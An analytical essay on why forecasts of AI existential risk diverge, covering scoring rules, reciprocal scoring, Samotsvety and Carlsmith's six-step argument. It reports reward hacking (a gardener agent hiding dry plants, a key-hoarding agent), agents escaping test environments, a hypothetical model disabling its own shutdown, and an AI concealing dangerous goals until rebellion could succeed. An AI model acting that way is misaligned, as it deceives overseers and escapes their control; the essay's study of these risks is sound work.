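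*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Hardly anyone would believe the forecaster, because skill at predicting elections has so little to do with aliens. A record on AI questions would be more relevant to AI risk than a record on elections. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organizers of the LEAP panel say they hope to find the members who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. However, most of the panel's questions concern what AI can do and how people use it, rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe.

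### What the year 2100 would show

Even the outcome that everyone is arguing about would tell us surprisingly little. Suppose that 2100 arrives without an existential catastrophe from AI. The skeptics in the 2023 study, with a final median of 0.12%, had given this outcome a probability of 99.88%. The concerned group, at 20%, had given it 80%. The likelihood ratio is

0.9988 / 0.80 ≈ 1.25

If an observer began the century thinking the two medians were equally likely to be right, and no catastrophe occurred, they would end it giving the skeptics' median only a 56% chance of being right. Counting each quiet year as a separate observation doesn't help, because each year's likelihood ratio is close to 1 and together they multiply to the same 1.25.

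If the catastrophe did happen, the evidence would be much stronger, favoring the concerned group by a ratio of 20 to 0.12, or about 167. But extinction would leave nobody to use that evidence, and survivors of a collapse would have more urgent concerns than judging forecasters.

This also affects anyone who forecasts for points. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts*, a post about one forecasting group's estimates, mentions a running joke on the forecasting site Metaculus that you do not lose points for being wrong if the world ends. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who assigns probability p to the world ending receives a penalty of p² if it survives. If that is the only case in which anyone counts the points, the best answer is 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. The commenter thought the effect might be minimal in practice, and many forecasters presumably answer honestly.

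An insurer can test a forecast of 10% because it has thousands of drivers. To test a forecast of AI risk in the same way, one would need many civilizations that developed AI under similar conditions. If the true risk were 1%, the chance that n of them would all come through safely is 0.99ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis when it gives what they observed, or anything more extreme, a probability below 5%, so we need

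0.99ⁿ < 0.05

Ruling out a 1% risk would take 299 civilizations, all without a catastrophe. Ruling out 20% would take only 14, and ruling out 0.12% would take about 2,500. We have only one civilization to observe, and we don't yet know its outcome.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, in practice, a record of other forecasts cannot show that someone habitually exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

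F is the better forecaster, but the essay estimates that it would take about a hundred million questions for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. That score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion questions.

G's floor, ε, is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below ε, which are 1% of the total. On those questions, F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is roughly ε, so over all questions it is roughly ε², or 0.0001. Luck also makes each forecaster's scores vary from question to question, with a variance of about 0.1. After N questions, luck still shifts the average score by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage stands out only if this shift is much smaller than ε², so N must be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. F's advantage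 in the Brier score is roughly ε³, so there N must be of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. These are only orders of magnitude. With the constants included, the logarithmic score requires about two billion questions.

But the essay assumes that F and G answer different questions, which is where most of the luck comes from. F may get many events that are close to a coin toss, on which even a perfect forecaster scores badly, while G gets easy ones. Tournaments normally give everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical forecasts and get the same scores on 99% of them, so only the remaining 1% could make their total scores differ.

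Take one of these shared questions, with a true probability p below ε. Under the logarithmic score:

- If the event does not happen, F gains about ε − p on G.
- If it does happen, which has probability p, F loses ln(ε/p).

For an event with a true probability of 0.2%, F usually gains 0.008 and very occasionally loses 1.6. To get F's average gain over all questions, we add up the gains and losses for every p between 0 and ε:

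average gain ≈ ∫ (ε − p) dp − ∫ p ln(ε/p) dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

The variance of the gap between their scores comes almost entirely from the rare losses:

variance ≈ ∫ p (ln(ε/p))² dp = ε²/4

With ε = 0.01, both are 0.000025. For a 95% chance of being ahead after N questions, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times its standard deviation:

N × ε²/4 = 1.645 × √(N × ε²/4)

N = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

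Under the Brier score, the average gain is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, so N = 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000. Having forecasters answer the same questions therefore reduces the number of questions needed from a hundred million or a trillion to about a hundred thousand. The figure of 108,000 for the logarithmic score is a little too low because it assumes that luck follows a bell curve, which is inaccurate when only about five of the improbable events would happen. Correcting for this raises the figure to about 140,000.

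That is still far more questions than any tournament includes. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a 2026 contest of 297 questions for AI forecasting bots. A team of ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of them. It would take more than 350 contests of that size to expose G.

An organizer who suspected this fault could detect it with far fewer questions by asking only about improbable events. In the thought experiment, only 1% of the questions distinguish F from G, so about 1,400 questions of that kind would be enough. If the events were really one in a million, 300 questions would show that G's 1% was too high, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 civilizations. Ordinary track records would not reveal the fault, as the essay says, but calling it "simply empirically undetectable" goes too far. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on grading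 statistical predictions, warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

A special test would also need many events that everyone agreed were improbable, such as record floods or sudden bank failures. Even then, the results might not apply to AI, because someone who exaggerates the chance of floods may not exaggerate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

The essay adds that scoring rules punish the opposite mistake severely. The logarithmic score, for example, imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster with only a vague idea of the risk should report something near the top of their range. Strictly, though, the best answer is the average, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should say about 5%. That is half the higher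 figure and 500 times the lower one, but it is hardly an exaggeration, because it is the probability at which that person should consider a bet fair. Superforecasters also have the most practice with such scores, yet they gave the lower estimates of AI risk.

### Grading forecasters against each other

For questions beyond 2030, the tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that can't be resolved for decades, or at all. In the basic version, organizers divide forecasters with strong records into independent groups and pay each person based on how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

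It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers would lead them to the truth. Imagine that three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, or all do a quick web search and say 100 million. But suppose they know that one of them always does serious modeling, which in this case leads to an estimate of 500 million. The other two then have to do the same work to win the prize.

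The argument requires everyone to believe that careful work leads to the same answer, which is in doubt for AI risk. In the 2023 study, the two camps still disagreed after two months of careful work. So a forecaster who wants to match a diligent colleague's forecast would first have to find out which camp the colleague belongs to.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions about the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for being close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received prizes at random. The group rewarded for being close to the panel was as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy on the main measure, and slightly less accurate on a secondary one. Both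 were more accurate than the control group.

This shows that agreement with good forecasters works as a substitute for accuracy when those forecasters are accurate. The superforecasters on the panel were more accurate than any of the three groups, but nobody knows whether a panel's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is accurate.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how many American lives various COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact with each other but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They were also paid to match each other's estimates of total deaths. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The United States reported nearly 379,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021, so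 careful forecasters who were paid to agree were badly wrong about the following year.

The reward can also lead people to report something other than what they believe. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, a forecaster cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize, and their best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and what they expect others to say. Forecasters who have no reason to think others disagree will answer honestly, because the two numbers are the same. But someone who puts AI risk at 20%, expects others to say 2%, and cares equally about truth and the prize should answer 11%. In a survey after the COVID-19 study, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though on average by only 15%.

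The tournament mostly avoided this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts separately from their predictions of the other participants' forecasts, so they could state their own views without losing points. But the score then measured how well they understood the other participants, and measured the quality of their own forecasts only indirectly.

Hadshar reports that, among both experts and superforecasters, participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The difference between high and low scorers is large for the experts.

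| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Top-scoring fifth of AI experts (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top-scoring fifth of superforecasters (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

In the 2025 results, short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so signs of short-run skill, such as agreement with the consensus, give little reason to trust the lower numbers. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed many ways of spotting good forecasters and found that such agreement is among the better signs of skill, behind only accuracy itself and ahead of expertise. Hadshar also cites evidence that people with high reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate over short periods.

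Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting what other superforecasters would say; the two groups were equally good at predicting what experts would say. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already know what the others think.

People may also use their own opinion as a guide to everyone else's. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. If most participants had been alarmed, the skeptics might have misjudged the others and scored badly, whatever the actual danger. But this habit alone would favor people near the middle of the group, and the top scorers' medians for extinction were below those of both groups. Some of them may have had better judgment in general, but the experts'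 top fifth contained only five people, too few to support a strong conclusion.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that participants in future tournaments who need to guess each other's answers can start from the 2022 medians, which are now public, and adjust them slightly. Estimates could then move closer together without anyone having learned anything about AI.

Supporters of the method promise little for distant dates. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that the method would be worth using even if it only modestly improved planning one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake.

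### Good records and high estimates

Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with each other about AI. Samotsvety, a small forecasting group, took first place on the platform CSET-Foretell, later called INFER, in both 2020 and 2021. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the group beat the second-best team by a large margin in both years. Several members are superforecasters. Twelve members list their average error on another site, Good Judgment Open, and all did 18% to 37% better than the median forecaster there.

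In September 2022, while the tournament was still running, Samotsvety (2022) published a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe prevents advanced AI first. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction. These are not quite the same question, because a takeover need not kill anyone. The two groups' forecasts are more comparable when both assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, while the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Existential catastrophe is a broader term than extinction, but it would have to be very broad to explain a gap of that size.

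Selection probably explains some of the gap between Samotsvety's estimates and the tournament's. Samotsvety recruited a few members through social connections, and it acknowledges that this tilted the group toward effective altruism. The five forecasters who had not been deeply involved in that movement before joining gave takeover a 14% chance and existential catastrophe 23%. Those estimates are lower than the whole group's but still far above the tournament's.

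Eli Lifland, a cofounder who wrote up the group's forecasts, trusts them more than those of superforecasters in general, but admits he is biased. Most members had at least read the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's long report on the danger of power-seeking AI and discussed it section by section over several weeks. When a reader asked why the Metaculus forecast was only 2% to 2.5% for what seemed to be a similar risk, Lifland replied that Metaculus users have an incentive to make shallow forecasts on many questions. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of those who forecast AI had done comparable reading. A superforecaster in the same discussion agreed that superforecasters do not always try as hard as they could.

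But effort cannot be the whole explanation. The skeptics in the 2023 study were mostly superforecasters, and their median estimate was still only 0.12% after they had spent a median of 80 hours working on AI risk.

Samotsvety's members also disagreed with each other. The 11 had good records, and most of them had studied the same report, but their estimates of AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, about a 350-fold difference in odds. Lifland's estimate was 35%, and he wrote that with more thought and discussion he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%.

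## Why do small disagreements about theory become large ones about risk?

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report most of the Samotsvety forecasters had studied, breaks the danger into six steps and gives each a probability, so readers can see where they disagree with it.

The six steps expand a shorter argument that Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out as four claims: developers build AI capable enough to threaten humanity; some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals; some of those seek power to achieve their goals; and people fail to stop them and permanently lose control of their future, which is the existential catastrophe.

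### How strong is each link?

The evidence for the first link has grown the most. In 2021 Carlsmith gave only a 65% chance that sufficiently capable AI would be possible and affordable by 2070. AI has since reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad and matched top virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes how developers turn language models into agents. A user states an objective, the model makes a plan, and software carries out the plan and reports the results so the model can adjust. Experts can still only forecast whether such systems will become able to overpower humanity.

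Evidence also supports the second link, though mostly on a small scale. Developers reward an AI system during training for something they can measure, and the system may learn to get the reward without doing what they wanted. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of a simulated gardener that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

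Thorstad accepts these examples but denies that they support the rest of the argument. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, but it is harmless. The argument depends on an AI that cares so little about people that it would sacrifice their whole future. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely in systems that understand human instructions as well as language models do. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

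That answer shows the model can recognize what people want, which the tomato gardener could not. It is weaker evidence of how a model would behave during a long task with little supervision. A system with dangerous goals would have reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad himself notes in discussing how hard such goals are to detect.

For the third link, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other systems. These agents took access nobody had given them, but the claim that such agents would go on to seek power over humanity still depends on theory.

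The fourth link depends on institutions as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that an AI that seeks power may not get it. It might need money, computers, human helpers or automated factories, and would have to obtain them undetected or despite resistance. People have held back from some technologies, such as human cloning, and cut back nuclear power after accidents. But competing companies may be unwilling to pay for safer systems, and an AI might behave well for years after its release because rebelling too early would fail, a combination that no past case has tested.

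### Is power useful for almost any goal?

The third link usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things help with nearly every goal, which Steve Omohundro developed in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. A robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off whichever of those goals it has. Money, computing power and information are similarly useful. If this is right, one can predict something about an AI's behavior without knowing its ultimate goal.

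Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and most of the evidence people offer supports it, but the argument for catastrophe needs the third. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

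Several researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. The best-known attempt, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, works by counting possibilities. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a building and stay in any of three rooms. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favorite, so there is only a one-in-four chance that it prefers shutting down. The paper's theorems cover sequences of states and rewards that count for less the later they arrive, but they also show that most ways of assigning the rewards favor keeping options open.

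Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. With 300 such states and three rooms, the same method of counting states implies that the agent will choose the sheep 99% of the time, which would make AI safety easy to solve. One could object that a clever agent would see that the sheep states are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will want, and the original result about shutdown is a much weaker prediction.

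This is a good objection to the theorems, though it doesn't show that real agents would accept being shut down. Tarsney takes a middle position. He proves that power is, in a certain sense, a convergent goal for agents that maximize expected utility, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. If one option brings money and another scientific knowledge, which gives more power may depend on what the agent wants to do. The theory predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome is useful whatever the goal. Such agents are also the furthest from anything people can test.

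### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science or hacking), makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would achieve. Each probability in the table is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
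| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of it seeks power and does over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

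Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and warned readers not to take it too seriously. When he put in low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new probabilities for the six steps in the report.

He also published reviews of the report in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and later added more. The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and an anonymous software engineer. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected answers from 21 superforecasters. The table shows everyone who gave a number for at least five steps, with Carlsmith's original figures for comparison.

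| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Major damage | Loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
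| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
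| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, merged some of the steps and multiplied 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%, which he gave as a lower limit. An anonymous computer scientist estimated less than 0.001% but may have misread one of the steps. The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest.

Garfinkel and Carlsmith disagree much less. None of their answers differs by more than a factor of 2.7, and on incentives they agree exactly. Yet the ratios at the six steps multiply:

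2.17 × 1 × 2.67 × 1.3 × 1.33 × 1.27 ≈ 12.7

Carlsmith's estimate is therefore about 13 times Garfinkel's, although someone listening to them discuss any single step might think they nearly agreed.

Thorstad and Tarsney are a more extreme case. Both philosophers accept that power is useful for many goals, and both have written papers saying that the existing theorems offer limited support for fears of catastrophe. In their reviews, however, Tarsney's overall risk estimate was about 160,000 times Thorstad's. Their disagreement about how hard it is to make AI safe accounts for a factor of 500, and their disagreement about whether damage would grow into a complete loss of human power accounts for another factor of 100. The reviews are older than the papers, so either philosopher may have changed his mind since.

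The superforecasters disagreed with Carlsmith mostly about the last three steps, where their medians multiply to 0.5% and his figures to 25%. They gave higher probabilities than he did to the first three steps, which multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. They seem to have expected AI to be capable and hard to make safe, but also expected people to contain it. Carlsmith wrote that their arguments had not moved him much.

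AI progress can settle only part of this disagreement, because forecasters doubt different steps of the argument. If everyone now agreed that such AI is possible and that companies have strong incentives to build it, the first two steps would be set to 100%. Carlsmith's original estimate would then rise from 5% to 10%. Wallace's would rise from 2% to 21%, because he mostly doubted that the technology would arrive by 2070. Thorstad's would rise to just 0.00015%, or about one in 700,000, because most of his doubts concern the later steps.

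### Six numbers multiplied

If someone gives each of six steps a 90% chance, the product is 53%. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and at 30% each it is 0.07%. The first person is three times as confident as the last at every step and ends up with an estimate more than 700 times as high:

(90% / 30%)⁶ = 3⁶ = 729

titotal notes that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which results spread over orders of magnitude. But independent errors partly cancel. If two people differ by a factor of two at each of six steps, and chance decides who is higher each time, their products will typically differ by a factor of about five. If the same person is higher every time, the products will differ by a factor of 64.

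With AI risk, the same person often gives the higher probability at every step, because one theory affects several steps. Someone who thinks capable agents naturally seek power will expect safe systems to be hard to build, failures to be serious and lost control to be hard to regain. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave at least 75% for each of these three steps, while Garfinkel gave no more than 50% for any of them.

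### Six stages of doom

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, such as the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. A 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages would have implied 25%.

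Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* attributes the mistake to ignoring how the stages depend on each other. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would survive each stage with a probability of 90%, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would survive each with a probability of 40%. His chance of surviving the first stage is then exactly 50%:

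0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

But his chance of surviving all six is not 1.6%. It is 11%:

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

Each success makes it more likely that he is a strong candidate. After four successes, his chance of surviving the other two would be 72%, close to the markets' estimate.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, as Carlsmith's six are meant to. But it is hard to imagine that situation properly. To judge Carlsmith's fourth step, that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage, one has to picture a world in which safe AI has already proved much harder to build than tempting but dangerous AI. People may also hesitate to put any single step at 98%, so each added step lowers the product.

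Critics have two further objections. The first is that a chain of steps leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith agrees and calls his estimate a lower bound, because someone might, for instance, build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a branching model with two routes to catastrophe, but it takes the probabilities in its scenarios from totals that experts had already announced, so it cannot show which total is right. The second objection is that survival also needs many things to go right, so Soares wanted a chain of steps leading to survival. Carlsmith reworded his steps as ways for things to go well and again got a 5% risk, although he admitted that by then he was used to his own numbers.

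Defenders of long chains reply that most elaborate stories about the future do fail somewhere. titotal points out that Silver's reasoning would have worked well for earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, who briefly led the polls before dropping out. Kaufman argues in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that listing the steps makes forecasters think about each one and protects them from excessive optimism about plans. He had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and he got a low number even though he wanted it to work. He therefore rejects the idea that only people looking for an excuse to doubt would use such a model. Carlsmith adds that a single overall guess can hide just as many assumptions.

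The alternative is also biased, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. A forecaster who lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 3% gets a total risk of 26%. If the right figure for each was 0.3%, the total should have been 3%.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that people who multiply uncertain steps underestimate the chance that the true risk is low, since one low value is enough to make the product small. If each of six steps has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, and we have no idea which, the average risk is 1.6%. In the typical case, with three high steps and three low ones, the risk is only 0.07%. More than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 in which all six steps are high. Bates is right that most of the possible worlds in this example are fairly safe, but someone who must give a single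 probability should still give the average, 1.6%.

The reviews give some idea of the size of the bias from multiplying. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his answers implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall because he distrusted the method. These corrections, by factors of about five and 1.5, are large enough to matter for policy, but they cannot explain why estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

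### One test, two readings

Experiments could correct a wrong theory, but people also use their theories to interpret experiments. Suppose that in a laboratory test an AI model disables the program that was about to shut it down. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence sees an early case of what the theory predicts. A skeptic may see an artefact of the test, because the researchers gave the model a task, set up a shutdown that would interrupt it, and left the model a way to prevent the shutdown. The model may then have continued the story much as fiction about AI would.

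Suppose both start with a 10% probability that advanced AI will generally resist human control, and agree that if this is true, a model would resist in this test 80% of the time. They disagree only about how often a model would resist if it is false. The first thinks a harmless model would resist 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 8 and seeing the model resist raises the estimate to 47%. The second thinks a harmless model would resist 70% of the time in a test like this, so the ratio is 1.14 and the estimate rises only to 11%. They started with the same estimate and saw the same result, but their estimates are now 36 percentage points apart.

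Researchers can reduce this problem by telling the model plainly to allow the shutdown, or by removing everything that makes the scenario resemble a story. If the model still resists, the skeptic's explanation becomes harder to defend. If it complies, the worried observer should be somewhat reassured, though the model might have complied because it recognized the test. In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that skeptics would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behavior, but the two sides would first have to agree on which demonstrations count.

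### Tool or agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for such underlying theories in a survey of 111 AI experts. Most were academics, and about 9% were safety researchers. Their answers tended to form two patterns, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Experts who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that we can always turn it off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Those who thought advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

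These are tendencies rather than separate camps. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain terms. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research.

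The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term "instrumental convergence" accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Learning about the concept might make people worry, or people who already worry might read more about it. Safety researchers know the term because of their jobs and are much more worried than the others, so even a small number of them could produce much of a correlation this weak. They were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so by Field's reasoning one could equally blame their concern on not knowing enough engineering. Only about 10% of the experts he emailed replied, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented.

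Field's survey included an experiment that avoids some of these problems. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Their views shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the skeptics in the 2023 study hardly changed their views after a much stronger one.

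## How much can evidence arriving by 2030 close the gap?

Arguments changed few estimates in the 2023 study, but participants could still say which future events would change theirs. Together with the organizers, they came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Every two weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues picked about 11 of the most promising and turned them into forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones, one of which would not resolve until 2070.

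For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen, and the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organizers could then calculate each participant's estimate of catastrophe if the event did not happen, because the present estimate must equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If both later estimates were higher than the present one, the present one should already be higher.

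### Two measures of a good question

A frightening event can make a poor crux if it is very unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave this only a 0.25% chance, so skeptics will almost certainly learn very little from the question.

The study's measure of how much a question can teach one person, called value of information, takes account of both the size of the change and its likelihood. It is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the person's uncertainty. For someone whose estimate is p, uncertainty is

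H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Suppose the crux has probability c, and the person's estimate would become a if it happens and b if it does not. Then

value of information = H(p) − [c × H(a) + (1 − c) × H(b)]

Dividing by H(p) compares the question with one whose answer would reveal for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The two examples Rosenberg and colleagues give are about as informative as the median participant's own best question.

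| Forecaster | Estimate now | Chance of the crux | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not | Share of the crystal ball's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% | About 5% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% | About 9% |

In this example, good news would lower the concerned forecaster's estimate, and bad news would raise the skeptic's. If the two events are independent, there is a 4% chance that both happen, which would bring the concerned forecaster to 6.2% and the skeptic to 3.37%, less than a factor of two apart. But there is a 64% chance that neither happens, which would leave them at 29.7% and 0.41%. The gap between them would then have grown from a factor of 25 to a factor of 72.

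A question can therefore be useful to both people even if its answer moves their estimates further apart. The study's other measure, value of discrimination, is how much closer together or further apart two people can expect their estimates to be once they know the answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect shared crux with Alice, who gives extinction a 1% chance, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it does not. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they will almost agree whatever happens, because they disagree only about whether this growth will occur, and by then they will know. If they had agreed on the chance of growth, they could not have expected the answer to narrow the gap in percentage points, because each estimate would stay the same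 on average.

### What each side wanted to know

The actual cruxes were much weaker. The table shows some of the most informative ones, with each group's median answers. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 25% and the skeptics gave 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Estimate if it happens, concerned | Chance, skeptics | Estimate if it happens, skeptics |
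|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers have halved their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other and stay at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| The 2022 superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1.00% |
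| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
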